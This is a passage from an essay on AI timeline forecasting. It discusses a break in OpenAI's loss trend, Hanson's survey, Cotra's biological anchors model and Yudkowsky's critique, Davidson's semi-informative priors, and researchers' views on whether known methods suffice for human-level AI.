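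The old line was already a poor guide to abilities. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of the company's progress came from later training and the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities.

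Nobody outside OpenAI knows what caused the break. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that a model from around March 2026 then combined two years of ordinary research with computing power that had become available in the meantime. gw considers this mundane explanation the default hypothesis and thinks METR should have included it. If gw is right, the break came from grind whose results were delayed and then arrived all at once, and the rate should fall again once OpenAI has caught up.

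AI systems may also be speeding up AI research. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks AI could help bring a burst of advances in training algorithms as early as 2027. If so, the fast rate of progress should last or increase. But nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread the pseudonymous author has kept updating, doubts that coding agents explain a similar speedup at Anthropic. On the same index of capabilities, OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when its reasoning models appeared and agents were still weak, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. The simpler explanation is that the two companies adopted the same new technique at different times. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found that progress on three of four measures sped up around the time reasoning models arrived.

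Part of the break could even be an artefact. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the graph's shape is an artefact, and that OpenAI acknowledges having had little held-out data. Mowshowitz himself doubts that the break is an artefact. More models and comparable records from other companies would help settle this. Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published in December 2026, also falls over time.

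A break like this shows that a smooth trend can depend on conditions the forecaster isn't tracking, such as whether a company can get its largest training runs to work. The break alone is not evidence of an insight.

### What timeline methods assume

In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked experienced AI researchers how far their own subfield had come toward human-level ability in the previous twenty years. The typical answer was 5 to 10 percent, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, reaching human-level ability would take two to four centuries. This extrapolation assumes that ideas and work will keep producing progress at the same rate, and it doesn't depend on whether known techniques are enough.

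The forecast has fared badly. At the rate Hanson's researchers reported, the field should have covered another 3.5 to 7 percent of the distance in the fourteen years to 2026. Over that period, language models went from producing barely coherent paragraphs to writing software and helping to prove new mathematical results. Some subfields, such as robotic manipulation, have progressed much less, and Hanson's figures may have been reasonable for them. But the researchers were describing progress before deep learning took over, so their estimates could not account for a change of method that had barely begun in 2012.

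In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, who later co-wrote the METR analysis, built a more elaborate model for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution's. Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, using biology for reference points. One was the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, about $10^{24}$ operations. Another was all the computation done by nervous systems over the course of evolution, about $10^{41}$ operations. Cotra gave most weight to estimates in between, based on training a neural network about as powerful as the brain. Cotra then projected cheaper chips, better algorithms and larger budgets to estimate when someone could afford the training run. The median estimate was around 2050.

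Cotra's estimate comes closest to supplying the premise that Armstrong and Sotala demand, because it gives that premise a probability. She put about 90 percent on at least one of the anchors being enough, so $p$ is about 0.9 in the notation used earlier. The argument for that figure is open to question, because the fact that evolution produced intelligence with a finite amount of computation doesn't imply that today's training methods would do so with the same amount.

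Yudkowsky attacked Cotra's model in a December 2021 essay that called biology-based timelines a trick that never works. Yudkowsky argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that the brain's consumption is almost no guide to how much an AI will need. That amount depends on the method, and people will probably build AI with methods that don't exist when the forecast is made. Earlier forecasters had also reasoned from biology, but with different anchors, and got different dates. In its defense, the model did include algorithmic progress and spread its estimate over many orders of magnitude. But it included that progress as a smooth trend, and Yudkowsky argued that a new method can change the requirement abruptly.

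In 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, went back over the model and found most of its inputs about right. The large error was the rate of algorithmic progress. Only one suitable study existed in 2020. It had found a 44-fold gain in image recognition over seven years, a halving time of about 16 months, and Cotra had assumed a slower rate of two to three years. Over a decade, halving every two and a half years gives a factor of 16, while halving every 8.4 months gives about 20,000. (If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the larger figure is available only to developers with very large budgets, but those are the developers the model is about.)

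That diagnosis suggests that a forecast based on steady work failed because one number was wrong. I don't think this fully answers Yudkowsky, since part of the error came from treating the effect of new methods as a slow, steady trend. Cotra's 2022 update, which moved the median to about 2040, listed several other reasons for shorter timelines.

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, took the opposite approach in a 2021 report on "semi-informative priors". Davidson set aside all evidence about how close AI seemed to be and treated its arrival as an event with an unknown hazard rate. Each year without success lowers the estimate of that rate. If $f$ is the chance of success in the first year of trying, the chance in the next year after $n$ failures is

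$$P(\text{success next year}) = \frac{1}{n + 1/f}$$

Davidson based $f$ on how often ambitious research goals succeed, and used 1 in 300 as a central value. If the field started in 1956, the chance of success is 1 in 365 in 2021 and about 4 percent by 2036. Including growth in researchers and computing power raised the central estimate to about 8 percent.

This method doesn't need the premise that known methods are enough. It gives a disciplined guess at $I(t)$, the chance of AI by date $t$ if they aren't. Its weakness is that it leaves out nearly everything people have learned since 1956, and by 2026 that evidence matters far more than the choice of $f$.

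Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers what the transformer findings mean for forecasts in which AI speeds up its own development. Davidson agrees that improvements which need scale make these forecasts less likely to come true, but guesses that companies measure their progress every few months against recent models. If so, the old comparison with LSTMs would barely inflate their figures. Davidson asks companies to publish the data.

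### Is a new idea still needed?

Amodei thinks known methods are very probably enough. This view goes back to Amodei's "big blob of compute" hypothesis, that a few raw inputs such as computing power, data and a trainable objective matter much more than clever techniques. In a February 2026 interview, Amodei gave about a 90 percent chance of AI on the level of "a country of geniuses in a data centre" within ten years, because reinforcement learning was showing the same steady returns to scale that pretraining had shown. Pachocki similarly says that the field's many techniques mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

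Alexander's essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) makes a different case for short timelines. Even if scaling runs out, the companies could turn their money and researchers to finding whatever comes next, which they have had little reason to do while scaling works. This argument doesn't require $p$ to be high. Alexander accepts that an insight may be missing but argues that a large, well-funded search would find it quickly. That is plausible, but the hazard rate is unknown, and more searchers help less if nobody knows where to look.

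Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in November 2025 that the age of scaling was giving way to a new age of research. His main reason was that models generalise far worse than people, who learn new skills from a few examples. The 2026 loss data are evidence against the narrower claim that pretraining had stopped producing gains, but they don't show that models now learn as efficiently as people. Sutskever expected a system that could learn like a human to arrive in 5 to 20 years.

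Yann LeCun, who left Meta to start his own company, has long called language models a dead end on the way to human-level AI. He thinks a system needs an internal model of the physical world in order to plan, and that it won't get one by predicting text. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, formerly of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that success at tasks people have already mastered and written about is weak evidence that a system can create new concepts. Claude's part in the Riemann proof weakens that objection, though Alpöge chose the setting and guided the work for months.

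Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, takes a middle position. He wants to push scaling as far as it will go and thinks one or two further breakthroughs may also be needed, but he expects human-level AI within years, not decades.

Hassabis's combination is consistent, because a missing insight makes both early and late arrival more likely. Suppose a forecaster thinks known methods will produce human-level AI in about ten years, give or take two. The chance of arrival within five years is then below 1 percent, since chips, data centres and training runs take time. Now suppose one idea is missing, that it has a 5 percent chance of being found each year, and that building the system takes one year after that. The median moves from 10 years to about 14 or 15, but the chance of arrival within five years rises to 19 percent, and the chance of waiting more than thirty years is 23 percent.

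Human-level AI could arrive early because a new method might need far less computing power than the known ones. In March 2025, Thane Ruthenis, who writes on LessWrong, argued that language models would not lead to human-level AI and that it would require a different approach, which someone would probably find in the 2030s but might find the next day.
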